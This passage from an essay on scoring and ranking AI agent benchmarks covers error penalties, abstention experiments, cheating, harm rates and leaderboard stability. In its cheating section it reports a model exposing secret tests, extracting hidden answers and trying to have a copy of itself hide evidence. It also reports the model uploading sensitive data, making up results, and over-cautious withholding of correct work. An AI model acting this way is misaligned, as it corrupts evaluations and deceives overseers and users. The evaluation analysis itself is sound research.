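In the three-agent example, A scores 6 and B scores 8 whatever the penalty c, because neither submitted anything wrong. C scores 7 − 3c, which is lower than A's score when c exceeds 1/3. When c exceeds 7/3, C's score is negative, which is worse than the zero an agent would get for doing nothing.

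The charge should reflect how much a wrong submission harms the user. Suppose a correct solution saves the user three hours of work. If the user typically loses an hour before discovering that a solution is wrong, c is 1/3 and A ties with C, ignoring the agents' running time. If discovering and undoing the mistake takes nine hours, c is 3. With a thorough automatic test suite, c is close to zero.

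Penalizing wrong submissions creates a loophole in suites that grade whatever a timed-out run leaves behind. An agent that doubts its work could let the clock run out instead of submitting, which would earn it a point if the work passed and lose it nothing if the work failed. A suite that penalizes wrong submissions should therefore give credit only for submitted work.

### Why accuracy tests encourage guessing

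Most tests of language models score a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. If a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, "I don't know" is never the best reply, because a guess has some chance of earning the point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way, including SWE-bench, in which models repair real software.

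They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the rule above with c = t/(1 − t), so thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% give penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Ideally the penalty would match the harm of a mistake, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on who uses the answer and for what. They think even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the test-taker knows it in advance. India's JEE entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT used similar penalties.

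In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a peer-reviewed version published in *Nature*, the same researchers (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) again argue that tests of accuracy reward unwarranted guessing. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, describes that paper's scale, which gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Agents rank in the same order on both scales, but their scores are very different. With t = 0.75, A averages 0.90 per task, B 0.95 and C 0.70. A reader could mistake 0.70 for a respectable score, although an agent that submitted nothing would get 0.75. Any leaderboard that uses such a scale should show the score for doing nothing.

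### Two competitions that charge for errors

#### SV-COMP

SV-COMP is an annual competition for verifiers, programs that try to establish whether another program has a certain property, such as never overflowing its integers. Each verifier has 15 minutes of processor time per task. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) gives the points, which the competition has used since 2021. The zero for no verdict appears in Beyer's 2024 report, *Software Verification and Witness Validation*.

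| Verdict | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The program has the property | +2 | −32 |
| The program violates the property | +1 | −16 |
| No verdict | 0 | 0 |

A wrong verdict loses 16 times as many points as a correct one gains, so a verifier should answer only if it is more than 94% (16/17) certain. At that ratio, C would score 7 − 48 = −41.

SV-COMP also makes lucky guesses less valuable. In most categories, a verdict earns points only if the verifier supplies a *witness*, a file with evidence for the verdict, and a separate program confirms it. A verifier that guesses without usable evidence therefore can't gain points but can still lose 16 or 32.

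Penalties for wrong verdicts changed the ranking in SV-COMP's 2026 category for concurrent programs. Dartagnan came second with 2,052 tasks solved and four wrong verdicts. iekke came third despite solving 2,473 tasks, because it gave 66 wrong verdicts, though these were only about 2.4% of its total. In the Java category, JayHorn finished with −2,472 points, while never answering would have scored zero. SV-COMP gives medals only for positive scores.

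Penalties for wrong answers don't explain every case in which a tool solves fewer tasks but ranks higher. In the overall ranking for C programs, UAutomizer beat CPAchecker by 31,472 points to 27,979, despite solving about 5,000 fewer tasks and making more errors (ten against four). It won because the overall score gives each of six categories the same weight, however many tasks the category contains. Adding the six category scores would put CPAchecker ahead, by 30,780 to 29,363.

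#### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that use language models to find and repair security flaws in open-source software. DARPA (2025) planned four rounds for the final, with only the last counting. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, the systems worked without human help, and each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language model credit.

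The official scoring guide, AIxCC (2025), gives 6 points for a patch that removes a flaw and passes the functionality tests, 2 for an input that reliably triggers a crash, and 1 for correctly judging whether a supplied bug report is true. Each value falls linearly over the time allowed, reaching half at the deadline. For a 60-minute limit, the multiplier at minute t is 1 − t/120, which is also the utility function behind PAR-2.

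The total for each piece of software is then multiplied by an accuracy factor:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of submissions that were accurate.

| Accurate submissions | Accuracy factor |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.94 |
| 25% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

A few mistakes therefore barely lower the score, while submitting a huge number of guesses removes most of it. Suppose a system has ten correct patches worth 60 points at full speed. It submits ten more, each with a 10% chance of being right, and one of them is. Its score rises to about 63 points, so even guesses this poor are worth submitting. Under SV-COMP's rule, the same guesses would ruin its score.

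The guide does subtract points in one case, when a system tries to earn extra credit by stating which patch repairs which crash and gets it wrong. At full speed, a correct pairing of a valid crash and a valid patch adds 4 points and an incorrect one subtracts 4. Ignoring the accuracy factor, submitting a pairing therefore raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be correct.

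C ranks very differently under the two schemes in the three-agent example if we treat all ten tasks as one piece of software and make each task worth 1 point.

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 6 | 8 | 7 | B, C, A |
| SV-COMP's 16-to-1 charge | 6 | 8 | −41 | B, A, C |
| AI Cyber Challenge multipliers | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | C, A, B |

C lost 48 points for its three wrong submissions under one rule and about 0.05 under the other. Both rules can be reasonable. Someone who relies on a proof that a program is safe may never look at the program again, whereas the maintainers of open-source software normally test a patch before they accept it. Similarly, the guide doesn't count patches as inaccurate if they build but fail the functionality tests, though they earn nothing, because programmers routinely revise a patch after seeing test results.

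The scorer could group a suite's agent tasks by how easily the user would notice an error and set a penalty for each group. C might then lose little for its broken program on a task with a public test suite, but several points on a task where it writes a financial report.

### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

Teams in SV-COMP and the AI Cyber Challenge knew the scoring rules in advance and could design their systems around them. Evaluators of language models usually state the rules in the prompt and hope the model will adapt to them, but recent experiments suggest that this doesn't work well.

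Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, earn 1 for a right one, and earn 0 for declining to answer. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. But the models still answered almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. On that test, with penalties of 10 or more, the ten models' decisions matched their stated confidence between 12% and 62% of the time. Also telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made hardly any difference.

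They then used the c/(1 + c) rule and each model's stated confidence to decide when it should answer, instead of leaving that decision to the model. This improved every model's score. GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.69 to almost zero, on a scale where the worst possible result is close to −1. Yet all ten scores stayed below zero, so never answering would still have scored higher. The models had not adjusted their answering to the penalty, and their stated confidence was also too high for the rule to bring their scores up to zero.

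Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on 1,000 short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of a subset of these questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The models apparently responded to the mention of abstaining rather than to the threshold.

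The prompt's wording matters for larger models too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tried one prompt on several models, with thresholds from 0 to 100%. The prompt that made GPT-4o abstain had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and found one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%.

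Moon reports that the four frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested in their *Nature* paper did abstain more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, they still scored below an agent that always abstained.

In all these experiments, a model answers each question in one go. An agent can run its program before submitting it, so it may judge its chances better and respond differently to a penalty for wrong answers. But the false finishes in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench suggest that agents overrate their work even when they have time left to check it. To find out whether a penalty works on agents, an evaluator should run the same tasks with penalties of 0, 1 and 9 in the instructions and compare which runs end in a submission. Measuring only the share of runs without a submission isn't enough, because one sentence about the option to abstain can change that share even if the size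 of the penalty has no effect.

A more dependable option is to put the rule in the harness. The agent would state its confidence with each submission, and the harness would pass on only those above the threshold. The confidence figures need calibrating first, so that submissions marked 80%, for example, are right 80% of the time. Moon found that this can fail when the tasks change. A threshold he calibrated on one set of trivia questions scored worse on another set, at 75%, than telling the models they could abstain.

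### When the agent cheats

An agent can pass the check without doing the task. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

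| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of the three estimates robust, and the choice between them also affects how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

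#### Why leaving the runs out doesn't help

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so dropping the disputed runs left METR with no data on those tasks and was not a neutral compromise. METR had little other data on long tasks, because only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

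An invented example shows how the scoring of cheating changes an agent's time horizon. The tasks take a person 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, and the agent makes ten runs at each length. It succeeds honestly in 9, 9, 8 and 6 runs at the four shorter lengths and cheats in all 20 runs at the two longest. With METR's formula and a slope of 1, its horizon is 6.8 hours if cheating counts as failure and 59 hours if it counts as success. Leaving those runs out gives 13.5 hours, but the longest remaining tasks take only eight. The point where success falls to 50% is therefore extrapolated beyond the data, and a small change in the results on shorter tasks could move it substantially.

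#### A reversal between two agents

How cheating is scored can also reverse a ranking. Suppose agent R passes 80 of 100 tasks, 20 of them by cheating, and agent S passes 65 without cheating. R ranks first if all its passes count, but drops to 60 and ranks second if the 20 cheated passes are scored as failures.

| Treatment of cheating runs | R | S | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 80% | 65% | R |
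| Count as failures | 60% | 65% | S |
| Leave out | 60 of 80, or 75% | 65% | R |

R cheated on 20 tasks, and to know which agent is more capable, we'd have to know how many of them R could have solved honestly. R is ahead of S if the number is more than five. We assume it is zero if we count the cheating as failure, 20 if we count it as success, and 15 if we leave those runs out, since R solved three-quarters of the other tasks. Fifteen is probably too generous if R cheated mainly where it was stuck.

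The evaluator can find out by closing the loopholes and running the 20 tasks again. Both agents need the rerun, because a task is broken if an agent can fool its check. The original runs should stay in the record because they show how R behaves when cheating is possible. Until the rerun is done, it is best to count cheating runs as failures in a ranking, since the user hasn't received the work. Someone judging whether a model is dangerous should also look at the higher figure, because an agent that has cheated may still be able to do the task.

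#### How much depends on detection

All three treatments need a reliable list of the cheating runs. If reviewers catch only 15 of R's 20 cheats, R scores 65% under the failure rule, level with S, and if they catch fewer, R leads. If they catch all 20 but wrongly flag six of S's honest solutions, S falls to 59% and R leads with 60%.

Under the failure rule, an agent that can't solve a task also has nothing to lose by cheating, because a detected cheat scores zero, the same as giving up. Suppose instead that a detected cheat scores −k, an undetected one scores 1, and reviewers catch a share q of cheats. Cheating then scores better on average than giving up whenever q is less than 1/(1 + k). If reviewers catch half of all cheats, a penalty of 1 point removes the advantage, but if they catch a tenth, the penalty has to be 9 points. METR's figures can't include such a penalty because a time horizon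 doesn't allow negative scores. Reporting the cheating rate in a separate column avoids the problem.

METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators could therefore report different cheating rates for the same model without either having made a mistake.

### Harm done on the way to success

An agent can do what the user asked and still cause damage, for example by deleting a colleague's files to free up space. A plain success rate counts this run as a success.

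One option is to count a task only if the agent completed it without breaking any rule. ST-WebAgentBench, a suite of web tasks with policies attached, calls this *completion under policy*. Similarly, in the AI Cyber Challenge, a patch that breaks the competition's rules scores 0 even if it stops the crash. The competition guide's example of an unacceptable patch is one that fixes a memory error by deleting every instruction that frees memory. The organisers disqualify a team for tampering with the competition's own infrastructure.

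In the three-agent example, suppose B broke a rule in three of its eight successful runs, and C broke a rule in each of its three failed runs.

| Agent | Solved | Solved without a breach | Runs with a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 of 10 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 3 of 10 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 3 of 10 |

Completion under policy ranks C first, A second and B last. But C broke the rules as often as B, and its score doesn't reflect this because the breaches came in runs that failed anyway. An agent that deletes a database and then fails the task gets the same zero as one that does nothing. The scorer therefore also needs a harm rate calculated over every run, successful or not.

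Completion under policy also treats all breaches alike. Reading a file without permission and publishing customers' passwords both turn a success into a zero. A weighted penalty can instead subtract a different amount for each kind of harm. If the penalty is 0.1 points for a minor breach and 5 for a severe one, B scores 7.7 when all three of its breaches are minor and 2.8 when one is severe. The weights are judgements about harm, so the scorer should set them before the runs and publish the number of breaches of each kind. Readers who disagree with the weights can then apply their own.

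#### Rare harms need their own column

A single score can hide a serious problem, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show. Before release, OpenAI took real user conversations with an earlier model and had the new model respond instead. Transformer reports that in about 0.25% of coding tasks from OpenAI employees, the model did something that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". Examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. The rate was higher than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI called the absolute number low and advised users to supervise the model's work, especially in long runs.

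A rate of 0.25% means one such action in about 400 tasks. A team that gives the agent 50 tasks a day would see one roughly every eight working days. Completion under policy would fall by at most 0.25 percentage points, too little for leaderboard readers to notice.

A weighted penalty can represent the harm if the weight is large enough. Suppose this agent solves 5 percentage points more tasks than a rival that never causes such harm. The two tie when the penalty for one harmful action equals the credit for 20 solved tasks. That penalty is probably too large for a made-up research result that someone spots the same day, but it could easily be too small for a leak of customer data.

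Small suites can't measure rates this low. With a true rate of 0.25%, a suite of 100 runs has only a 22% chance of containing any harmful actions, and reaching 95% takes about 1,200 runs. Finding no harmful actions in 100 runs is therefore almost no evidence that an agent is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's replayed conversations are better suited to measuring rare harms because they can supply many ordinary tasks. But the developer supplies both the tasks and the judgement of what counts as harm, which is a weakness when the results are used to rank agents.

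### Whether heavy penalties reward doing nothing

Critics can reasonably object that heavy penalties teach agents to be useless. An agent that never submits anything makes no mistakes and breaks no rules. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong submission, it scores 0 and beats C, which solved seven tasks but scores −2. It would also come first in a ranking by harm rate alone.

The objection doesn't apply if the penalty matches the actual harm. If each wrong submission harms a user three times as much as a correct one helps, C's user ends up worse off than someone with no agent. A and B still score higher than the idle agent under any penalty, because all their submissions were correct.

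If the penalty for a wrong answer is larger than the harm it does, an agent can score better by withholding work that would be worth submitting. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of being right, a right answer is worth 1 point to the user, and a wrong one does 1 point of harm. Submitting is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points to the user on average, but with a penalty of 3 points the agent would lose 0.6 points on average and would score better by not submitting. On difficult software tasks, SV-COMP's 16-to-1 penalty would give nearly every current agent a lower score than submitting nothing, which would be absurd for most users.

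Agents may also be more cautious than the scoring rule requires. Suppose B reads about a charge of 3 in its instructions and withholds four of its eight correct solutions. Its score falls from 8 to 4, which puts it behind A, and the caution prevents no errors. There is some evidence of this in question answering. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when it was supposed to answer at anything above 10% confidence. In Moon's own tests, the line about abstaining had much the same effect whatever the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, a rule based on the models' calibrated confidence did clearly better than that line, so some of the questions they declined were worth answering. (Moon had calibrated the confidence on the same questions, which flatters the rule.)

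Moon also cites a 2026 study by Che and colleagues in which reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its choices, could produce a model that always abstained.

An evaluator can detect over-caution by running the same tasks with and without the error penalty in the instructions. If an agent usually solves a task without the penalty but submits nothing with it, the penalty has deprived the user of a solution. For risky actions, the suite needs tasks in which the alarming step is correct, such as deleting an old customer record at the customer's request. An agent that refuses has failed the task, but a count of harmful actions alone would not show that failure.

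The leaderboard should show the harm rate next to the success rate and include a row for an agent that does nothing. Readers can then see whether an agent with no recorded harm completed any tasks. SV-COMP similarly awards medals only for positive scores, so a verifier that gives no answers can't win one.

### What a penalty can't change

If an agent doesn't know about a penalty and its developer never trained it on one, the penalty can change the agent's ranking but not its behavior. C would have made the same three wrong submissions whether the scorer later subtracted 1 point or 16. The new score may still help a buyer choose between the agents as they are, but it doesn't show how C would behave if it knew that errors were heavily penalized. Kalai and colleagues also consider it unfair to grade a model using a penalty that wasn't in its instructions.

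Training a model for a fixed penalty appears to work better than stating the penalty in the prompt. Moon describes a 2025 study by Mohamadi and colleagues in which a single model that received the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it, even after training. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better at high penalties than a rule applied from outside the model. Moon also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow stated thresholds, but it didn't follow new ones consistently. A company with one kind of task and a known cost of error could therefore train an agent for that cost, but the organizers of a public leaderboard can't expect the same agent to adapt to whatever number appears in the instructions.

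Training against errors and cheating also has a risk, because only detected cases are penalised. An agent can improve its score either by cheating less or by hiding it better. METR considers it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI caught and reported it. METR also approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its written reasoning, since punishing what the model writes there could teach it to conceal its intentions. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

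An evaluator can estimate how many cheats the reviewers miss by planting known cases among the runs they inspect. If they find 15 of 20 planted cheats, they probably catch about three-quarters of the real ones. R's 15 detected cheats would then suggest a true count of about 20, which would lower its honest total from 65 to 60, behind S. The estimate depends on how closely the planted cases resemble real ones, and staged cheating is likely to be easier to spot than an agent's own.

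## Ranking the agents and testing whether the order holds

Eight of the rules from the earlier sections rank A, B and C in five of the six possible orders. Each agent comes first under at least two of these rules.

| Rule (times in minutes) | A | B | C | Order | Suits a user who |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 80% | 70% | B, C, A | has a firm one-hour deadline and gains nothing from an earlier answer |
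| Mean time on solved tasks | 10 | 45 | 20 | A, C, B | knows beforehand which tasks the agent will solve |
| PAR-1 | 30 | 48 | 32 | A, C, B | may need the answer at any moment within the hour |
| PAR-2 | 54 | 60 | 50 | C, A, B | has a fallback that takes one hour |
| PAR-10 | 246 | 156 | 194 | B, C, A | has a fallback that takes nine hours |
| Time per success | 50 | 60 | 26.4 | C, A, B | reruns the agent until an automatic check passes |
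| Human fallback of three hours | 102 | 84 | 72.5 | C, B, A | hands each failed task to a person |
| One point off per wrong submission | 6 | 8 | 4 | B, A, C | loses as much from a wrong result as a right one gains |

Few users know beforehand which tasks an agent will solve, so the mean time on solved tasks is a useful description but a poor basis for a ranking. A scorer who picks a scoring rule after seeing the results can make any of the three agents win. It is safer to pick the rule before the runs, based on what users do after a failure.

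### Points for beating other agents

All eight rules are *absolute*, meaning an agent's score depends only on its own runs. A *relative* score awards points for doing better than other agents. The usual method is a Borda count, named after a voting rule. In a simple version, an agent that solves a task gets one point for each other agent that solved it more slowly or not at all.

In the three-agent example, A ranks first even though it solved the fewest tasks. It gets 12 points because it beats both rivals on all six tasks it solved. C gets between 8 and 11 points and B between 3 and 7, depending on which tasks each of them solved.

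Relative scores also depend on who enters. Suppose X, Y and Z attempt five tasks.

| Tasks | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 4 and 5 | timeout | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Points with all three entered | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Points without Z | 3 | 2 | – |

Adding Z to the comparison moves Y from below X to above it, although X's and Y's own runs stay the same. Z is a slower copy of Y, so Y's developer could win by entering Z.

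*On the Evaluation of (Meta-)solver Approaches* (Amadini, Gabbrielli and colleagues, 2023) describes a more extreme case. Some solver competitions have scored each entrant by how much worse the best combination of entrants would do without it. Suppose one solver handles 99 of 100 problems and another handles only the remaining one. The first solver wins until somebody enters a duplicate of it. Removing either copy then makes no difference to the combination's results, so both copies score zero and the solver that handled one problem comes first.

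Relative scores are useful when there is no fixed standard to measure against, as in games. *CATArena* (2025) ranks coding agents through tournaments in games such as chess and bridge. Over four repeats, most agents' ranks had a standard deviation of less than one place, though Doubao-Seed's reached about two in some events.

### The 2009 SAT vote

The SAT Competition had used a relative score since 2005, designed by Allen Van Gelder, which gave extra credit for problems that few other solvers could handle. When the SAT Competition (2009) called for a vote on a replacement, it listed two criticisms of this score. First, the score combined two separate aims. Users want the solver most likely to solve their problems, while researchers want to reward one that solves what others can't. Second, each solver's score depended on the other entrants.

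The organisers rescored the 2007 results to show voters what each proposal would do. In one category, the solver TTS had the highest score under the old scheme, with 36,457 points against minisat's 24,601, even though TTS had solved 37 problems and minisat had solved 71. One of the proposals summed the logarithms of the running times and added a penalty for each unsolved problem. A version of SATzilla that had solved 69 problems beat minisat under this proposal with penalty factors of 10, 100 and 1,000 but lost with a factor of 10,000.

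*The SAT 2009 competition results* (Le Berre, Roussel and colleagues, 2009) reports that nine entrants voted to rank solvers by problems solved, with total time breaking ties. Four preferred total time with penalties for timeouts and for every family of problems in which a solver solved nothing, and three preferred total time with only the timeout penalty. The slides show no votes for the logarithmic rule or the old scheme.

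The SAT Competition's organisers also excluded a solver from any category in which it gave a wrong answer, according to the *minisat hack track* (2009) results page. Under these rules, B would beat A, and C would not be ranked. The exclusion is reasonable for solvers, which rarely make mistakes, but on a suite of long agent tasks it could exclude every agent.

#### Careful ranking

Van Gelder objected that timeouts had become the only thing that counted and that the ranking gave no measure of statistical significance. In 2011 he proposed *careful ranking*, which compares solvers two at a time. It requires no assumptions about how running times are distributed, so the scorer doesn't have to invent a completion time for a stopped run. Small differences in time can count as ties. A third solver can't affect the order of a pair, and a researcher can run a new solver on the same problems later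 to see where it would have ranked.

He tested the method on the 2009 results by simulating shorter time limits, counting slower successes as timeouts. The top positions changed far less often under careful ranking than under the official rule.

Pairwise comparisons can produce a cycle. If X, Y and Z finish one task in that order, a second in the order Y, Z, X and a third in the order Z, X, Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two tasks to one. Van Gelder found a cycle among the low-ranked solvers of 2009 but none among the leaders.

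Whoever ranks the agents also has to decide which time differences are small enough to count as ties. Suppose C solved A's six tasks and one more, but took between five and 15 minutes longer than A on each shared task. If differences under five minutes count as ties, A beats C by six tasks to one. If the cutoff is 15 minutes, the six shared tasks are ties and C wins by one task to none.

### Opposite winners from the same solver data

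Amadini and colleagues compared evaluation measures on 15 collections of problems, using results from six programs that choose a solver for each new problem. Two measures used in international competitions gave opposite results for the programs ASAP and RF.

ASAP ranked first and RF last on the *closed gap*. The closed gap is the PAR-10 scale from the section on time penalties, reversed so that the best single solver scores 0 and a perfect chooser scores 1. ASAP and RF swapped places on the MiniZinc Challenge score, a version of the Borda count. RF was faster on 11,983 problems and ASAP on only 3,618, but ASAP solved more problems in total.

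The MiniZinc score exaggerates small differences because it depends on the ratio of two times. A program that takes 3 seconds against another's 9 gets 0.75 points, the same as one that takes 300 seconds against another's 900. RF stayed ahead of ASAP until Amadini and colleagues treated even differences of more than 1,000 seconds as ties.

The closed gap can also exaggerate differences. In one collection, the best single solver was almost perfect, so the gap was tiny, and RF scored −19.2 despite solving over 90% of the problems. Without that collection, RF's total is 1.0 and ASAP's is 8.9, so ASAP still leads.

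Amadini and colleagues consider ASAP the better program. They suggest dividing the time difference by the time limit instead of using the ratio of the times. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, a program that takes 3 seconds gets 0.503 points and one that takes 9 seconds gets 0.497. If they take 300 and 900 seconds, they get 0.8 and 0.2. This change made the ranking much more stable.

An agent leaderboard's headline score should be absolute, because new agents arrive every few weeks and an old agent's score shouldn't change when a new one is added.

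### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Before comparing two agents, the scorer should check that both attempted the same tasks. If one skipped a group of tasks, the comparison can cover only the rest, and the scorer should note this on the leaderboard.

Success rates alone don't show how certain the order of two agents is. That also depends on how often they succeed on different tasks. Suppose B and C's results on the ten tasks overlap like this:

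| | C solved | C failed |
|---|---|---|
| B solved | 6 | 2 |
| B failed | 1 | 1 |

B leads C by one task, or 10 percentage points. The scorer can get an interval for this lead by bootstrapping, as METR does for its time horizons. Each draw picks ten tasks at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and keeps B's and C's results on each task together. B is ahead in about 62% of the draws, level in 20% and behind in 18%. The middle 95% of the draws run from a 20-point lead for C to a 40-point lead for B, so ten tasks are too few to show which agent is better.

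With 100 tasks in the same proportions, the interval would run from −0.6 to +20.6 points, which still barely includes zero. If B had instead solved all 70 tasks that C solved and ten more, the interval would run from about 4 to 16 points. The success rates are 80% and 70% in both cases, but only the second interval excludes zero and so shows that B is better.

The scorer should resample tasks instead of individual runs, keeping each task's runs together. Suppose C makes five runs of each of the ten tasks and always succeeds on seven and always fails on three. Treating the 50 runs as independent gives its 70% success rate a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Resampling tasks gives about 28 points, because the extra runs add no new tasks. If the suite contains families of similar tasks, the scorer should resample whole families.

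A leaderboard with ten agents has 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, a separate 95% interval for each pair's difference in score would still show a winner in about two pairs by chance. A scorer who chose a single pair to compare before the runs can use an ordinary interval, but claims about the whole table need wider intervals that allow for the number of comparisons. *Competitions in AI* (2023) makes this allowance when it resamples the problems in solver competitions, and it groups solvers whose scores don't differ significantly.

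### Changing the limit, the penalty and the doubtful runs

An interval accounts for the chance involved in selecting the suite's tasks, but only for a fixed scoring rule. The scorer should therefore also vary the rule's settings and report the range over which each pair of agents keeps its order.

| What varies | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit from 10 to 60 minutes, by success rate | A ahead below 45, then B | A ahead below 20, then C | C ahead from 20 to 45, then B |
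| PAR penalty from 1 to 10 | A ahead below 2.5, then B | A ahead below 1.33, then C | C ahead below 3.67, then B |
| Human time after a failure, from 0 to 8 hours | A ahead below 1.5 hours, then B | C ahead throughout | C ahead below 4.9 hours, then B |
| Points lost per wrong submission, from 0 to 3 | B ahead throughout | C ahead below 1/3, then A | B ahead throughout |

No two agents keep the same order in every row, so a public leaderboard for readers with all these needs should show the three agents as tied. For a company whose staff take between two and four hours per task, the order is always C, B, A, although the company would need far more than ten tasks to rely on it.

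Almost any two agents can swap places if the range of settings is wide enough, so the scorer should fix the range beforehand and include only settings that some reader might want. For example, the check should leave out a ten-minute limit if every reader can let an agent run for at least an hour.

Evaluators can vary the weight given to cost in the same way. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) compares agents on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked ahead of o4-mini as long as an extra dollar per conversation counted for less than about 5 percentage points of success. Readers can compare that figure with what a solved request is worth.

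When some runs are doubtful because of suspected cheating, refusals or missing grades, the scorer can calculate each agent's success rate twice, counting all its doubtful runs first as failures and then as successes. The order of two agents holds if the leader's lowest rate is above the other's highest. The order of agents R and S from the section on cheating doesn't hold, because R's rate is between 60% and 80% and S's is 65%.

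When a pair of agents fails any of these checks, the leaderboard should give both the same rank. Breaking the tie by a half-point difference would restore an order that failed the checks.

### How stable published leaderboards are

Huang applied a similar procedure to SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories. He gave each repository equal weight and ranked one agent above another only if it led by at least 2 percentage points and the interval excluded zero. Of the 45 pairs of agents in the top ten, five had a stable order, one had an order that depended on the weighting, and 39 were unresolved. When he widened the intervals to allow for all 45 comparisons, no pair had a clear winner.

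Weighting repositories equally lets one with few tasks count as much as one with many, which tends to widen the intervals. More pairs of agents might therefore be distinguishable under the plain success rate. Even so, two of the top submissions scored 79.2% and 78.8%, a difference of two tasks out of 500, which is too small to justify choosing one over the other.

Other suites also separate groups of agents better than they separate agents with adjacent ranks. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026) tests agents on 77 game-development tasks. When its evaluators resampled the tasks 100,000 times, the top-ranked agent came first in 31.7% of the samples and placed in the top three in 78.5%.

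Repeating the runs gives a similar result. Liu and colleagues found the same agents in first, second and last place in all three rounds of *Accelerate Bench*, and only two or three of the 28 pairs of agents changed order between any two rounds. Their published score uses each task's median run. Averaging all three runs instead would put Grok 4.6 ahead of GLM-5.3-Flash and move DeepSeek-V4-Flash from seventh place to fifth, so the choice between median and mean affects the order about as much as random variation between runs does.

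A ranking can also stay much the same on new tasks. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) ranked 24 entries on public tasks and again on held-out ones, and the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.88. It also compared each pair of entries on only the tasks that both could solve alone, and the higher-ranked entry won in 271 of 276 pairs.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that, across eight benchmarks, rankings were more stable than predictions of absolute scores. It therefore recommends testing new agents only on tasks of medium difficulty and saving full runs for occasional checks. This keeps a ranking up to date with fewer runs, but a buyer can't learn from it how often an agent will succeed.

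#### When the rule or the grader changes

Changing the scoring rule can alter the ranking more than drawing a new sample of tasks. In *UnityBench-Mini3D*, four ways of giving partial credit ranked 32 configurations almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.978. But all four were variants of the same approach, and rankings can differ far more between rules that treat bad results very differently.

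Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, compared GSO and SWE-fficiency, two suites in which agents make programs faster. Eight submissions appear on both leaderboards, and nine of the 28 pairs are ranked in a different order. Part of the difference comes from SWE-fficiency's scoring rule, which gives a submission's ten worst tasks, out of 498, between 58.5% and 82.8% of the total weight. Limiting the penalty for poor results on a task changed six of the eight ranks and reversed the order of eight pairs.

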